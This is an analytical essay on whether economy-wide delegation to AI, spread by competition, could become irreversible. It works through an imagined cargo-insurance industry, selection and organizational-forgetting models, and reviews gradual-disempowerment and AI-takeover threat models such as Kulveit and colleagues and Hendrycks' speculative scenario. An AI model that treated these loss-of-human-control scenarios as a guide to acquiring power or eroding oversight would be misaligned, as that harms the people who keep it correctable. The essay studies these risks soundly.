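# Loss of human-run alternatives and the irreversibility of delegation to AI

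## Why delegation spread by competition may be harder to undo than delegation by choice

Delegation to AI means giving AI systems decisions or tasks that people used to handle. Firms delegate mainly to cut costs and work faster, and a single firm that regrets doing so may be able to hire people again. Several writers on AI risk argue that delegation across a whole economy would be harder to reverse, because competition would put the firms that kept people in charge out of business. Reversal requires a human-run alternative, meaning a firm, unit or trade able to do the work with people making the decisions. If these writers are right, we should be less confident that society could reverse a bad decision about AI later.

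### One industry, two histories

In an imaginary industry, twenty firms insure cargo ships. Each employs thirty underwriters, who judge how risky a voyage is and set the price of the policy. Handling a policy costs $100 with human underwriters and $60 with an AI system, and competition tends to hold the price $20 above cost.

Suppose that all twenty firms begin with human underwriters and sell at $120. One firm delegates, cuts its price to $110, and takes customers from the others while earning $50 on every policy. The others have to follow, and the price settles at $80, where every firm again earns $20 per policy. Later, the firms come to believe that the AI systems misjudge rare disasters, and most want to return to human underwriters. But a firm that returned alone would spend $100 on a policy that sells for $80, so none does. The industry is in an equilibrium, a state in which no firm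 gains by changing its own conduct while the others keep to theirs. An agreement among the firms, probably backed by a regulator, could end it. If all twenty returned together, the price would rise to $120, shipowners would pay the difference, and the firms would earn the same amount per policy as before. This example assumes that the firms still employ their former underwriters, in claims or sales.

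With a different starting point, twelve firms use human underwriters and eight newcomers have used AI since their founding. The newcomers sell policies at $80. The older firms lose $20 on each policy they sell at that price, and all twelve close within ten years. The share of firms using human underwriters falls from 60 percent to zero, although no firm decided to give them up. This is selection, in which an industry's make-up changes because some firms grow while others shrink or close, without any firm changing how it operates.

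A survey at the end would find that AI prices every policy in both industries. But an agreement to bring back human underwriting would have very different effects in each. Firms that gave up human underwriting can promise to resume it, while the eight newcomers employ nobody who knows how to do it, even if they sign the same agreement.

Competition can spread delegation by putting pressure on managers to switch, or by forcing some firms to close and so determining which firms exist. Delegation is choice-driven when it spreads because existing firms decide to adopt it, even if their only other option was bankruptcy. AI companies' own research is a current example. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes firms passing work to AI agents under competitive pressure while people still set the general direction and make the final release decisions.

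Economic theories of delegation mostly fit the industry whose firms chose to switch. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, reviews these theories and finds that they share a premise, that an organisation sets its own decision boundaries and can revise them. The review also cites Aghion and Tirole (1997), who distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A chief underwriter who signs whatever the system proposes keeps formal authority but may have little real authority left. Taking decisions back could therefore be hard even for a firm with the clear right to do so. The difficulty is more basic when competition has replaced the firms that relied on human decisions with firms that delegated from the start. The replaced firms no longer exist to take decisions back, and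 the right to revise decision boundaries is of little practical use to a firm that has never worked any other way.

### What a reversal needs

Much of what the closed firms knew was never written down. Some of it was tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot fully record, such as an underwriter's sense that a shipowner's account of an old engine is implausible. Some of it was in routines, the regular ways of working that an organization's members carry out together and maintain by repetition. For example, no underwriter alone could reproduce the weekly meeting at which underwriters challenge each other's largest quotes. Organizational forgetting is the loss of know-how through staff turnover, idleness or poor records, and it can happen even in a firm that is otherwise thriving.

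To bring back human decision-making, an industry needs five things:

1. Skilled people, in sufficient numbers, who can still do the work and are willing to.
2. Working routines, so that these people function as a firm and do not merely share an office.
3. Equipment and suppliers. For ship insurance this includes surveyors who inspect hulls and loss records in a form that people can read.
4. A way to train successors, which usually means junior posts where beginners handle simple cases under supervision. Without it the return lasts only as long as the careers of those who came back.
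5. Paying customers, or a public body that pays in their place.

The staff, customers and equipment that a human-run firm needs disappear at different speeds. A firm can stop training people the day it delegates, and nobody will notice for years because the experienced staff are still there. Customers may leave first if they care only about price. Some of these also take longer to replace than others, even for a firm with money. A new firm can buy equipment in months if a manufacturer still makes it, but it can get twenty years of experience only by hiring someone who already has it.

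### Four grades of irreversibility

People use the word "irreversible" for several conditions, and the claim about competition is more plausible for some of them than for others.

The mildest case is a slow return. All five requirements survive, and once the industry wants human decision-making, it can restore it with some months or years of rehiring and practice. In a costly return, a requirement has been lost and somebody must pay to rebuild it. For example, the training scheme has lapsed or the surveyors have found other work. The rebuilders can still copy a working example, perhaps a small specialist firm or an industry abroad.

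Hysteresis is the persistence of a state after its cause has gone. Let *h* be the cost of handling an insurance policy with people, *a* the cost with AI, and *r* the cost of restarting human underwriting, spread over the policies a firm expects to write. Ignoring the cost of installing the AI, a firm delegates when *a* is below *h* and returns only when *a* exceeds *h* + *r*. Suppose *h* is $100 and *r* is $30. If AI costs $60, the firm replaces its underwriters. If the AI cost later rises to $110, people would be cheaper, but the firm does not rehire them until it passes $130. Hysteresis overlaps with costly return, since the restart cost produces the gap, but they differ in whether anyone is determined to return. A government that insists on human underwriters has to pay the restart cost, whereas if nobody is willing to pay it, the industry continues to use AI.

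Extinction is the most severe grade, in which no working example of the human-run alternative remains to expand or copy. Bringing it back would require re-creation, which means rebuilding the lost capability from records, artefacts, surviving practitioners or fresh research. Re-creation sometimes works, so the biological term is slightly misleading. A claim of extinction also has to state its scope, because a trade can be extinct in one country and thriving in another.

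Even the extinction of human-run alternatives, then, does not establish that their loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation by itself does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Nor does a failure to recover by some date. According to the paper, a claim of permanence must explain why the realistic routes back would stay closed. The paper distinguishes the influence people have at a given time, on a notional scale from 0 to 1, from the probability of avoiding permanent loss of that influence, given the process under study. It gives no numbers for either, but the distinction fits the two insurance industries well, since human influence over prices is equally low in both while the chance of restoring it may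 differ a great deal.

### The argument that resisters disappear

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the claim, covering whole economies, states and cultures. They argue that these systems serve human interests tolerably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. AI that replaces the labour and thought weakens both of these influences. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens, and firms that grow rich on AI can spend some of the money on influencing the rules meant to restrain them. The end point they describe is a humanity that can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, even though no AI system has seized power.

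Kulveit and colleagues write in their summary that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually be "displaced by those who do not". They are more careful when discussing the economy, where they say firms with strict human oversight would "likely" be at a significant disadvantage, "potentially" to the point of becoming uncompetitive. AI systems may come to make better and faster decisions about investment and supply. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Human labour also carries minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, with few equivalents for AI. Each of these gives firms a reason to delegate and also makes firms that refuse more likely to fail. Kulveit and colleagues do not separate the two effects, so their argument does not distinguish an industry whose firms switch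 to AI from one in which the firms that resist close.

One of their mechanisms, anticipatory disinvestment, does not require any firm to close. When a task looks likely to be automated, firms spend less on training people for it and young people stop choosing it as a career, even though the AI is not yet ready. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more likely and more necessary. Of the listed requirements, this undermines the training of successors, and it does so everywhere at once. Even a firm committed to never delegating has to recruit from a generation that expects the job to disappear. Because expectations drive the process, skills could decline even if the AI later proves worse than expected.

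Kulveit and colleagues also quote a 2023 taxonomy by Critch and Russell, in which automated companies come to prefer dealing with other fully automated companies because the deals go through faster. If that happened, human-run firms would lose suppliers and customers for a reason unrelated to the quality of their work.

Much of the argument is verbal and has not been modelled. The one trajectory that the paper plots, inspired by simulations of Korinek and Suh, shows wages as the share of tasks still left to people falls to zero. It does not show which firms close or what happens to their staff. The paper lists the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as a question for research. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it, even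 for military systems alone. There is also a gap between the mechanism and the conclusion. Kulveit and colleagues think recovery might become impossible mainly because the usual means of correcting course would stop working. They say lost skill speeds up adoption, but do not examine whether people who had lost it could go back.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in this account makes the danger worse. He finds no loops in which the damage provokes a response that slows it. Collective action and open conflict are also largely missing, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects actual trajectories to branch and sometimes to reverse. The objection seems about half right. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answer that pressure in one system spreads to the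 others and weakens the attempt. But they do not weigh the resistance against the pressure. Neither does Jedlička, who describes his historical analogies as mainly heuristic. In the insurance industry, shipowners, unions or a regulator might keep a few human-run firms in business, and a few would be enough to prevent such firms from disappearing.

### Earlier and later versions

The claim that those who resist delegation lose out appears earlier in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), as part of a story that Hendrycks labels hypothetical and speculative. In the story, companies check AI output carefully at first, drop the checks after months or years without a correction, and then give AI systems open-ended goals, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted". Hendrycks is mainly concerned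 with selection among AI systems, meaning which designs people copy and which they drop. He assumes selection among firms without arguing for it. In the same story, corporations with less capable AI designs copy better ones, so these firms survive and adopt the designs by choice. He makes a fairly mild claim about reversal, that it may be challenging to roll back the power of AI systems once they control key parts of the world.

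The later *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) goes further, describing an "irreversible entanglement" with two causes. Essential infrastructure and markets come to depend on AI so heavily that removing it risks collapse, and people lose the skills they would need to take command again. These causes differ in how hard they make it to return to human control. The paper compares the dependence to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense cost, so a return would be costly but still possible. The loss of skill could lead to extinction, but the paper asserts this loss in half a sentence and does not say how complete it would be.

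Some 2026 papers include permanence in their definition of disempowerment. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, defines gradual disempowerment as a permanent loss of human agency through institutional mechanisms. Sienicki and Sienicki consider disempowerment permanent only if people lose both their meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) distinguishes its own topic, how individual users give up judgement to a chatbot, from the "more permanent, structural, and pervasive" condition that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It adds that teams of people and AI could outcompete purely human labour even where the team's output departs from what people working alone would value. On that view, partial delegation would be enough to push out firms that refuse to delegate at all.

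Defining a loss as irreversible does not show that it is permanent, as Sahoo's "capacity cascade" illustrates. In the cascade, experts leave institutions that always spend their money on the latest crisis, until the capacity for long-term planning falls below a threshold. Rebuilding remains possible in theory but does not happen, because it competes for funds with AI systems that look like better value. Sahoo calls this irreversibility. By the grades above it is hysteresis, or a costly return that nobody has chosen to pay for, and a legislature could end it by budgeting differently.

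### Two doubts

The contrast between the two insurance industries assumes that firms which delegate by choice keep what they need to return to human underwriting, which may well be false. The twenty firms had 600 underwriters. If careers last thirty years, ages are evenly spread and training stops on the day of delegation, twenty underwriters retire each year. After fifteen years, 300 remain, all of them fifteen years out of practice, and they no longer hold the weekly meeting where they challenged each other's quotes. After thirty years, none remain. Human underwriting has then gone extinct even though no firm closed, so selection may not be necessary for extinction.

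On the other hand, know-how may outlive the firms that held it. When the twelve human-run insurers close, their 360 underwriters still have their skills. Some join brokers or shipping companies, others retire but can still be consulted, and a liquidator sells the loss records. A few shipowners with unusual vessels may keep paying for human judgement, which would let the trade survive as a niche. If so, competition may not be sufficient to eliminate human underwriting either.

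Selection might even preserve skill for longer, because firms that refuse to delegate go on practising, and perhaps training, until they close. If the twelve closures are spread evenly over ten years, the underwriters who lost their jobs will have been out of practice for about five years on average by the end of the decade, compared with ten years for everyone in the industry that switched all at once. Anticipatory disinvestment would narrow the difference, because failing firms attract few recruits.

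Selection seems to remove the organization around a skill more thoroughly than choice does. A firm that chose to switch still has customers, capital, some of its old staff, and possibly managers who remember the merits of the old way. When a firm closes, its staff scatter, and no other firm has an interest in paying to reassemble them. How much this matters depends on how fast skills and routines decay inside a firm that has stopped using them, compared with how fast they disperse after a firm closes. Formal models of selection can show what follows from given rates, but evidence is needed to establish the rates and to determine which of the two processes is at work among firms now using AI.

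## Models of selection among firms and of firms that forget

In the simplest model of selection, an industry has two kinds of firm, and each kind grows at its own steady rate. Suppose that the sales of human-run firms grow by 2 percent a year and those of AI-run firms by 12 percent. The gap between these rates, 0.10 a year, is the growth disadvantage *s* of the human-run firms. Their market share *x* then changes according to

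*dx/dt* = −*s x*(1 − *x*)

where *dx/dt* is the change in the share per year. Biologists use the same equation for two strains of bacteria competing in one flask.

The decline is fastest when human-run firms have a 50 percent share, because the product *x*(1 − *x*) is largest there. With *s* = 0.10, they lose 2.5 percentage points a year at that share, but only a tenth of a point a year at a share of 1 percent. The ratio of human-run to AI-run sales, *x*/(1 − *x*), shrinks by the same proportion every year, which makes it easier to calculate how long a decline takes. A fall from 50 percent to 1 percent reduces this ratio from 1 to 1/99, and the time required in years is the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6, divided by *s*. That is 46 years at *s* = 0.10 and 9 years at *s* = 0.50.

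In the imaginary ship insurance example, human-run firms began with 60 percent of the market, assuming all twenty firms were the same size, and were gone within ten years. If an insurer with less than 2 percent of the market cannot cover its fixed costs, *s* was about 0.43 a year.

Suppose a government later taxes AI underwriting heavily enough to reverse the sign of *s*, so that human-run firms grow faster by 0.10 a year. If those firms still hold 1 percent of the market, they need 46 years to get back to half. At 0.1 percent they need 69 years, and each further tenfold reduction adds another 23. A share of zero stays at zero however large the tax is, because selection only multiplies existing shares.

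In the equation, the share keeps halving but never reaches zero. Extinction happens only because firms come in whole units, so the smallest size at which a human-run firm can work matters a good deal. A portrait painter needs a room and a few clients a year, so the trade can survive on a minute share of the market for pictures. A ship insurer needs surveyors, capital and a team of underwriters, so it fails while its share is still large enough to show up in the statistics.

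Market share is also a poor measure of how much capability remains. With the growth rates above, human-run firms' share falls to 1 percent after 46 years, but only because AI-run sales grow 250-fold while their own sales grow to two and a half times their starting level. The human-run firms could be employing more people than ever. In a market of fixed size, the same fall in share would mean that their sales had shrunk by a factor of fifty. The number of human-run firms and the number of people they employ are better evidence of whether such firms are disappearing.

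The shape of the decline also doesn't show its cause, because choice-driven delegation and selection can produce the same curve. Suppose that no firm ever closes. Each year, each human-run firm has a probability *s* of comparing itself with another firm picked at random, and it switches to AI if the other firm uses AI. The other firm uses AI with probability 1 − *x*, so the human-run share falls by *s x*(1 − *x*) a year, exactly as before. To tell the two causes apart, a researcher has to follow individual firms and record which ones converted and which ones closed.

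### Entry after a loss

Real industries have new entrants, and established firms sometimes experiment. Both can bring back a type of firm that has died out. To allow for them, let a small fraction *m* of AI-run business pass each year to human-run firms that somebody has just founded or converted:

*dx/dt* = −*s x*(1 − *x*) + *m*(1 − *x*)

The human-run share no longer falls towards zero while AI-run firms have the advantage. It settles at *m*/*s*, where new entry balances the losses. With *s* = 0.10 and *m* = 0.001, that is 1 percent of the market.

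If human-run firms have disappeared completely and policy then gives them a growth advantage of 0.10, entry at *m* = 0.001 a year lets them reach half the market in about 46 years. This takes 23 years at *m* = 0.01 and 69 years at *m* = 0.0001. Even very rare entry therefore makes recovery possible, though slow, so whether the loss is permanent depends on whether *m* is really zero.

The rate of entry, *m*, is unlikely to stay constant for decades after the human-run firms close. In *Organizational Learning*, a review of how organizations change their ways of working, Levitt and March (1988) describe firms as drawing from a pool of alternative routines and adopting better ones when they discover them. The rate of discovery depends on how rich the pool is and on how hard and in what direction firms search. When the last human-run insurer closes, the pool loses its only working example of human-run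 insurance. A founder can still consult records, hire retired underwriters or study an industry abroad, but each of these becomes less useful with time.

A declining rate of entry can make a loss permanent even though entry was possible at the start. Suppose the chance that somebody makes a serious attempt to restart human underwriting is about 5 percent in the year after the last closure, and falls by 10 percent a year as the old staff age. The total expected number of attempts is then 0.05/0.10, or 0.5, and the probability that anyone ever tries is 1 − *e*^(−0.5), about 39 percent. Attempts made while AI is still much cheaper will fail, so only those made after conditions change can succeed. If conditions start to favour human underwriters after five years, the chance of a later attempt is about 26 percent. If that takes twenty years, the chance is under 7 percent.

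These rates are invented, but the calculation shows that anyone who calls the loss permanent has to establish that the chance of a restart falls quickly compared with the time it takes people to want one. If something such as a foreign industry or a well-kept archive holds that chance above a floor, an attempt will come eventually. But with a floor of half a percent a year, the average wait is 200 years, so the loss is practically permanent for anybody alive at the time.

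Restarting a human-run alternative also becomes innovation rather than routine once no example remains. In *Toward a Neo-Schumpeterian Theory of the Firm*, Winter argues that a theory of the firm in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter, the economist of innovation, needs a realistic distinction between routine and innovative behaviour. When twelve human-run insurers are operating, opening a thirteenth is close to routine because the founder can hire a team that already works together. Opening the first one in thirty years is innovation, even though the product is old, and carries innovation's usual failure rate.

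### Routines as memory

The selection equation treats being human-run as a fixed property that a firm either has or lacks. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, offered a theory of what firms pass on and how they lose it. They simulated industries in which firms follow habitual rules, whereas in standard economic theory every firm picks the best method from a known list. Their central concept is the routine. Felin and Foss (2004), in *Organizational Routines*, summarise the approach as one in which routines vary across a population of firms, selection changes their relative weights, and routines persist over time as genes do.

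Nelson and Winter start from individual skill, which they define as "a capability for a smooth sequence of coordinated behavior" that is normally effective in its usual setting. In driving a car, one of their main examples, a practised driver makes many choices without deliberating, and much of the skill is tacit. Routines are an organization's equivalent of skills, and they also store what it knows. According to AcaWiki's summary of their book, *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, firms "remember by doing". An insurer's records may describe the underwriters' weekly meeting, but the insurer keeps the ability to hold a useful one by holding it every week.

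On this account, an insurer that delegates underwriting to AI and moves its thirty underwriters to the claims department immediately starts to forget how to underwrite, even if none of them leaves the company.

Routines also settle conflicts within a firm, and Nelson and Winter call this settlement a truce. In an insurer, for example, sales staff want low quotes and underwriters want safe ones, but the two groups have settled who can override whom and no longer fight about it every day. Foss (2002), in *Bounded Rationality and Tacit Knowledge in the Organizational Capabilities Approach*, traces the idea to earlier work by Cyert and March and objects that Nelson and Winter use it to sidestep what motivates people. The objection is fair, but the idea is still useful for thinking about reversal. An insurer that reopens its human underwriting department also reopens the dispute, and its sales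 staff will have grown used to instant quotes from a machine.

Foss objects more broadly that the concept of a routine covers too much at once, including behaviour, organizational arrangements, memory and incentives. He and Felin go further in their joint chapter, arguing that collective concepts such as routines lack a foundation in individual people, and that what looks like a property of the organization may just reflect who works there.

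This dispute matters to anyone who wants to bring back a closed firm. If a routine amounts to the skills of its members, then the 360 underwriters who lost their jobs still have the whole capability among them, and a rich enough investor could recover it by hiring them. If a routine exists partly in the relations among people, hiring them recovers only some of it, and the underwriters have to work out the rest together. Levitt and March take the collective view, describing routines as independent of the individuals who carry them out and able to survive considerable turnover. That seems right for an insurer that has thirty underwriters and replaces one each year, because the other 29 can show the newcomer how things are done. But it shows only that a routine can survive gradual turnover. When a firm closes, all thirty leave on the same day, and no colleagues remain to teach a newcomer.

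We need evidence as well as theory to determine how much of a capability is collective. Pavitt reviewed two decades of work that followed the 1982 book and concluded that understanding had advanced most where researchers added empirical evidence to the book's concepts, and least where the discussion stayed theoretical.

### Copying and search

Entrants and expanding firms have to copy routines from somewhere. Nelson and Winter distinguish replication, in which a firm copies its own routines, from imitation, in which it copies a competitor's. A firm that opens a second office can use the first as a template, send experienced staff over, compare results, and go back to the original whenever something goes wrong. Nelson and Winter still expect replication to cost money and produce an imperfect copy. An imitator sees the competitor's product, perhaps hires a few of its former employees, and has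 to guess at the parts of the routine it cannot observe.

Some copying errors turn out to be improvements, but because errors happen, it matters how many examples survive, not only whether one does. If three human-run insurers remain, an entrant who gets something wrong can compare them to see which practices they share. If only one remains, the entrant cannot tell an essential practice from a local habit, and if none remain, the entrant has only a description to copy.

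Search is the other source of variety. In Nelson and Winter's theory, firms repeat their routines until results become unsatisfactory, then look for an alternative that is good enough rather than the best. The search itself follows a routine for changing other routines.

The eight AI-run insurers show how this could prevent a return to human underwriting. Each earns $20 a policy in an ordinary year, which its owners find satisfactory, so nobody investigates whether people would judge rare disasters better. A season of terrible storms would make the insurers start searching, but Levitt and March's point about the direction of search would still apply. Their engineers know how to retrain the system, and their suppliers have a new version to sell. An insurer would consider human underwriting only if somebody in the company remembered it as a workable method and knew where to find people who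 could do it. The search may end with a satisfactory repair to the AI system long before that happens.

This is a reason to expect low entry, but it does not prove that there would be none. After a very large loss, ordinary repairs would look inadequate and firms would search more widely. Outsiders might also enter. For example, retired underwriters who believe that AI-run insurers misprice a particular kind of ship have a motive to set up a small firm just when the incumbents are in trouble.

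### How selection uses up variety

Metcalfe (1994), in *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process*, adapted a result from the geneticist R. A. Fisher to express the link between variety and change as a formula. If firms with below-average costs gain market share in proportion to their cost advantage, the industry's average cost falls at a rate proportional to the variance of costs across firms, with each firm weighted by its market share.

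The insurers' cost per policy is $100 with people and $60 with AI, so when each kind of firm has half the market, the average cost is $80 and the variance is 400. With *s* = 0.10, the average then falls by $1 a year. When human-run firms have only 1 percent of the market, the variance is about 16 and the average falls by 4 cents a year. When their share reaches zero, the variance is zero and selection can no longer lower the average, because it has removed the cost differences between firms that it depends on.

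The formula also applies when AI-run firms become the more expensive kind. Suppose that a new kind of risk raises their real cost, including losses from bad pricing, to $130 a policy. If humans still ran half the market, selection would begin to correct this at once, because the cheaper human-run firms would expand. With no human-run firms left, the variance between the two kinds would be zero, so competition between them could not bring the average cost down, and customers would pay more.

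Selection could still act on the differences among AI-run firms, but how much this would help depends on their suppliers. If half of the market uses a system that costs $58 a policy and half uses one that costs $62, the variance is 4, a hundredth of what it was between people and AI, and selection is a hundred times slower. If all the insurers rent the same model, there is almost no variation to select on. An industry with many independently developed systems would be in a much better position, though it would still lack whatever human underwriters did that no AI system did.

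Winter had made a related point in 1964, when he criticised the idea that competition reliably leaves only the most profitable firms. The type of firm that would do best in later conditions may fail in earlier ones and be gone when the later ones arrive. The 1982 book extends the argument to the survivors. Competition has tested their routines only in the circumstances that occurred, so their survival is little evidence of how they would perform in circumstances that were rare or absent. For example, twenty calm years at sea would show that AI-run insurers are cheap in calm years, but not how they would perform in stormy ones.

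Variety need not run out, because innovation replaces what selection removes, and Nelson and Winter included both in their models. The worry about delegation is that selection would remove human-run firms in a decade or so, while re-creating them would take longer. The models take both rates as inputs, so they don't establish whether re-creation would be slower.

### How the inferior type can win

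In the models so far, the growth disadvantage *s* was constant and the type with lower costs won, but neither needs to be true. Carroll and Harrison (1994), in *On the Historical Efficacy of Competition between Organizational Populations*, simulated two populations of organizations that compete for the same resources. They took their rules from organizational ecology, a field of sociology that studies how kinds of organization multiply and die out. Under those rules, a new kind of organization struggles while it is rare, because customers, lenders and recruits do not yet take it for granted. As its numbers grow, it first becomes more accepted, so more such organizations are founded and fewer fail. Later growth mainly adds competition. Carroll and Harrison made one population the stronger competitor and found that the weaker could still come to dominate, for instance when it had a head start.

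A small change to the selection equation captures the core of this. Let the growth advantage of human-run firms depend on how common they are:

*dx/dt* = *k*(*x* − *θ*) *x*(1 − *x*)

Human-run firms gain ground when their share is above the threshold *θ* and lose it when their share is below. The constant *k* sets the strength of the effect. Something like this is plausible in ship insurance, because many human-run firms can share the cost of surveyors and training, while a few would each have to pay the full cost.

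With *θ* = 0.4 and *k* = 0.5, human-run firms win when the two kinds have equal shares, so by that test they are the better type. But if an early burst of cheap AI pushes their share down to 30 percent, they keep losing share even after AI's price advantage has gone. When their share is near zero, their disadvantage is 0.20 a year. A remnant of 1 percent therefore keeps shrinking in this model, whereas in the simple equation a remnant was enough to ensure recovery once policy had reversed the sign of *s*.

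This is hysteresis at the level of an industry, but a temporary subsidy can reverse it. A subsidy that adds 0.30 a year to the growth of human-run firms would lift them from 1 percent to the 40 percent threshold in about 29 years, after which they would continue to gain without it. A subsidy that adds 0.15 would never start them growing, however long it lasted. The failure of a modest subsidy would therefore not show that human-run firms were inferior, since a larger one might have succeeded.

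Levitt and March describe a similar mechanism inside a single firm, which they call a competency trap. A firm that gets good results from an inferior procedure uses it more and improves with practice, so it never gains enough experience with a superior procedure to make that one worth using. They give the standard typewriter keyboard as an example of the same process in a whole society.

Studies of aircraft factories in the 1930s and 1940s found that the labour cost of the *n*th airframe was roughly the cost of the first multiplied by *n*^(−*a*), where *a* is a constant. The same pattern fits many other products reasonably well, although learning rates vary widely. If human underwriting followed such a curve and each doubling of experience cut costs by 10 percent, an insurer restarting after the closures with a hundredth of its predecessors' experience would spend about $200 to handle a policy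 that had cost them $100. A regulator who compared the restarted firm with an AI-run one might conclude that human underwriting had always been this expensive, even though most of the difference came from lack of practice.

Levitt and March note, however, that an inferior procedure is unlikely to hold its place if the alternatives differ greatly in potential. If AI misjudged risk so badly that insurers kept going bankrupt, their inexperience with human underwriting would not keep AI in use for long. The trap can also delay delegation. Levitt and March think it is especially harmful when the newer procedure is the better one, because firms have years of practice with the old. Insurers with experienced underwriters and no experience of AI would therefore tend to delegate later than cost alone would justify, which gives human-run firms some protection during the period when a remnant is easiest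 to keep.

### Firms that forget

In the models above a human-run firm keeps its full ability until it closes. Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues (2010), in *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics*, built a model in which firms learn by selling and also forget. Two firms compete for a buyer in each period. Each has a stock of know-how *e*, and a firm with more know-how produces more cheaply. From one period to the next the stock changes according to

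*e*′ = *e* + *q* − *f*

where *q* is 1 if the firm makes the sale and 0 otherwise, and *f* is 1 if the firm loses a unit of know-how and 0 otherwise. The probability of losing a unit is

1 − (1 − *δ*)^*e*

where *δ* is the rate of forgetting. One way to read the formula is that each unit has a probability *δ* of coming under threat in a period, and the firm loses one unit if any of them does. A firm with more know-how therefore forgets more often. With *δ* = 0.05, a firm with one unit has a 5 percent chance of losing it. With 10 units the chance that it loses one is 0.40 a period, and with 20 it is 0.64.

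Besanko and colleagues show that learning and forgetting together can produce anything from moderate leadership by one firm to complete dominance. The dominance appears when forgetting is moderate, so forgetting does more than cancel some of the learning.

The reason lies in where a firm's know-how settles. It stops rising, on average, when the firm is as likely to make a sale as to lose a unit of know-how. Suppose that a leading firm makes 90 percent of the sales and a lagging firm 10 percent. Suppose also that each doubling of know-how cuts costs by 15 percent, that know-how beyond 15 units brings no further saving, and that no firm falls below one unit. The table gives the result for three rates of forgetting.

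| Rate of forgetting *δ* | Level at which the leader's know-how settles | Level at which the laggard's know-how settles | Laggard's cost compared with the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | above 15 units | 10.5 units | 9 percent higher |
| 0.05 | above 15 units | 2.1 units | 59 percent higher |
| 0.80 | 1.4 units | 1 unit | 9 percent higher |

When firms forget slowly, even one sale in ten is enough for the laggard to eventually gain nearly all the useful experience, and the gap in cost becomes too small to keep customers away. When firms forget very fast, the leader cannot keep its lead. Neither firm has much reason to cut prices to gain experience that will be gone in a few periods, so both remain inexperienced. At intermediate rates of forgetting, the leader sells enough to replace the experience it loses, but the laggard does not. The leader's costs therefore stay lower, which lets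 it keep making most of the sales.

The table takes the split of sales as given, whereas the firms in the model set prices and look ahead, which makes the outcome harsher. When the two firms are nearly level, a sale is worth far more than its price because it adds to the seller's know-how and denies the other firm experience. Both therefore cut prices aggressively, sometimes below cost. Once one firm has fallen clearly behind, it has less reason to compete on price, and the leader can raise its own. Besanko and colleagues also find multiple equilibria. With the same costs and the same rate of forgetting, an industry may be shared or dominated depending on how each firm expects the other to behave, so measuring *δ* would not be enough to predict which.

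The two firms in this model are of the same kind and neither uses AI, but the mechanism changes what we should expect from the selection equation. As a human-run insurer loses customers, its underwriters handle fewer cases, their judgement deteriorates and its cost per policy rises. Its growth disadvantage *s* therefore increases as its share falls. The decline from 50 percent to 1 percent would take less than the 46 years calculated earlier, and the surviving firms would be worse at underwriting than the firms were at the start. Two or three struggling insurers would keep human underwriting in existence, but perhaps at a fraction of its former quality. Estimating that fraction requires measured rates of forgetting.

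In the basic version of the model, dominance need not be permanent, because neither firm can leave the market. A firm that has forgotten everything stays in business at the lowest level of know-how, and because buyers differ in their tastes, one of them will occasionally choose it, and the sale starts its learning again. With *δ* = 0.05, if a public buyer directed half of all orders to a laggard with 2 units of know-how, the laggard would reach 10 units in roughly 35 periods. In the terms used for the insurers, dominance here is therefore a case of costly return rather than extinction.

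This result depends on two assumptions, and both can fail. The first is that the firm that has lost its know-how stays open. A real insurer with costs 59 percent above its rival's would probably close, leaving the public buyer no firm to support. The second is that a firm without know-how can still make the product, but at a higher cost. An inexperienced underwriter can still price a voyage, though badly. In some other trades, a team without know-how produces nothing that works, so even a patient customer would have nothing to buy. Recovery would then have to begin with research, paid for before the first sale.

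Know-how in the model also belongs to the firm and comes from its sales. The model contains no experts who retire and no beginners who need simple cases to practise on. A firm that delegates those cases to AI may have rising sales and excellent senior staff but train no successors, and its know-how would look secure by every measure that Besanko and colleagues use.

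## Models of how AI use affects the training of human successors

When AI takes over part of a job, people lose the practice that came with it. Five papers from 2026 model this loss formally and differ on whether it would last. In some models, skill returns gradually once people take the work back, while in others it can fall so low that it keeps declining even after the AI is removed.

### A threshold for recovery

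*Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models the ability to frame an unfamiliar problem, test alternatives and change course. People maintain this ability by exploring, which includes diagnosing a problem unaided and trying several solutions. For example, an underwriter explores by working out why the quote for an old tanker looks too low, rather than approving the AI's quote after a glance.

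Let *z* be the stock of adaptive capacity and *s* the amount of exploration, both between 0 and 1. Capacity changes according to

*dz/dt* = *η s z*^*γ* (1 − *z*) − *ρ*(1 − *s*)*z*

The first term is growth, where *η* measures how effectively exploration builds capacity. The second is loss, where *ρ* is the rate at which capacity decays if nobody explores at all. AI enters through exploration:

*s* = *s*₀ − *αa*

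Here *a* is the intensity of AI use (from 0 to 1), *s*₀ is exploration without AI, and *α* is the amount of exploration that AI replaces.

Whether there is a trap depends on the exponent *γ*. Battu sets it above 1, which gives increasing returns, so an hour of exploration builds more capacity where plenty already exists, because the learner has mentors, colleagues and tested ways of diagnosing a fault. With *γ* = 2, halving a small stock of capacity halves the loss but cuts growth to about a quarter, so below some level loss exceeds growth.

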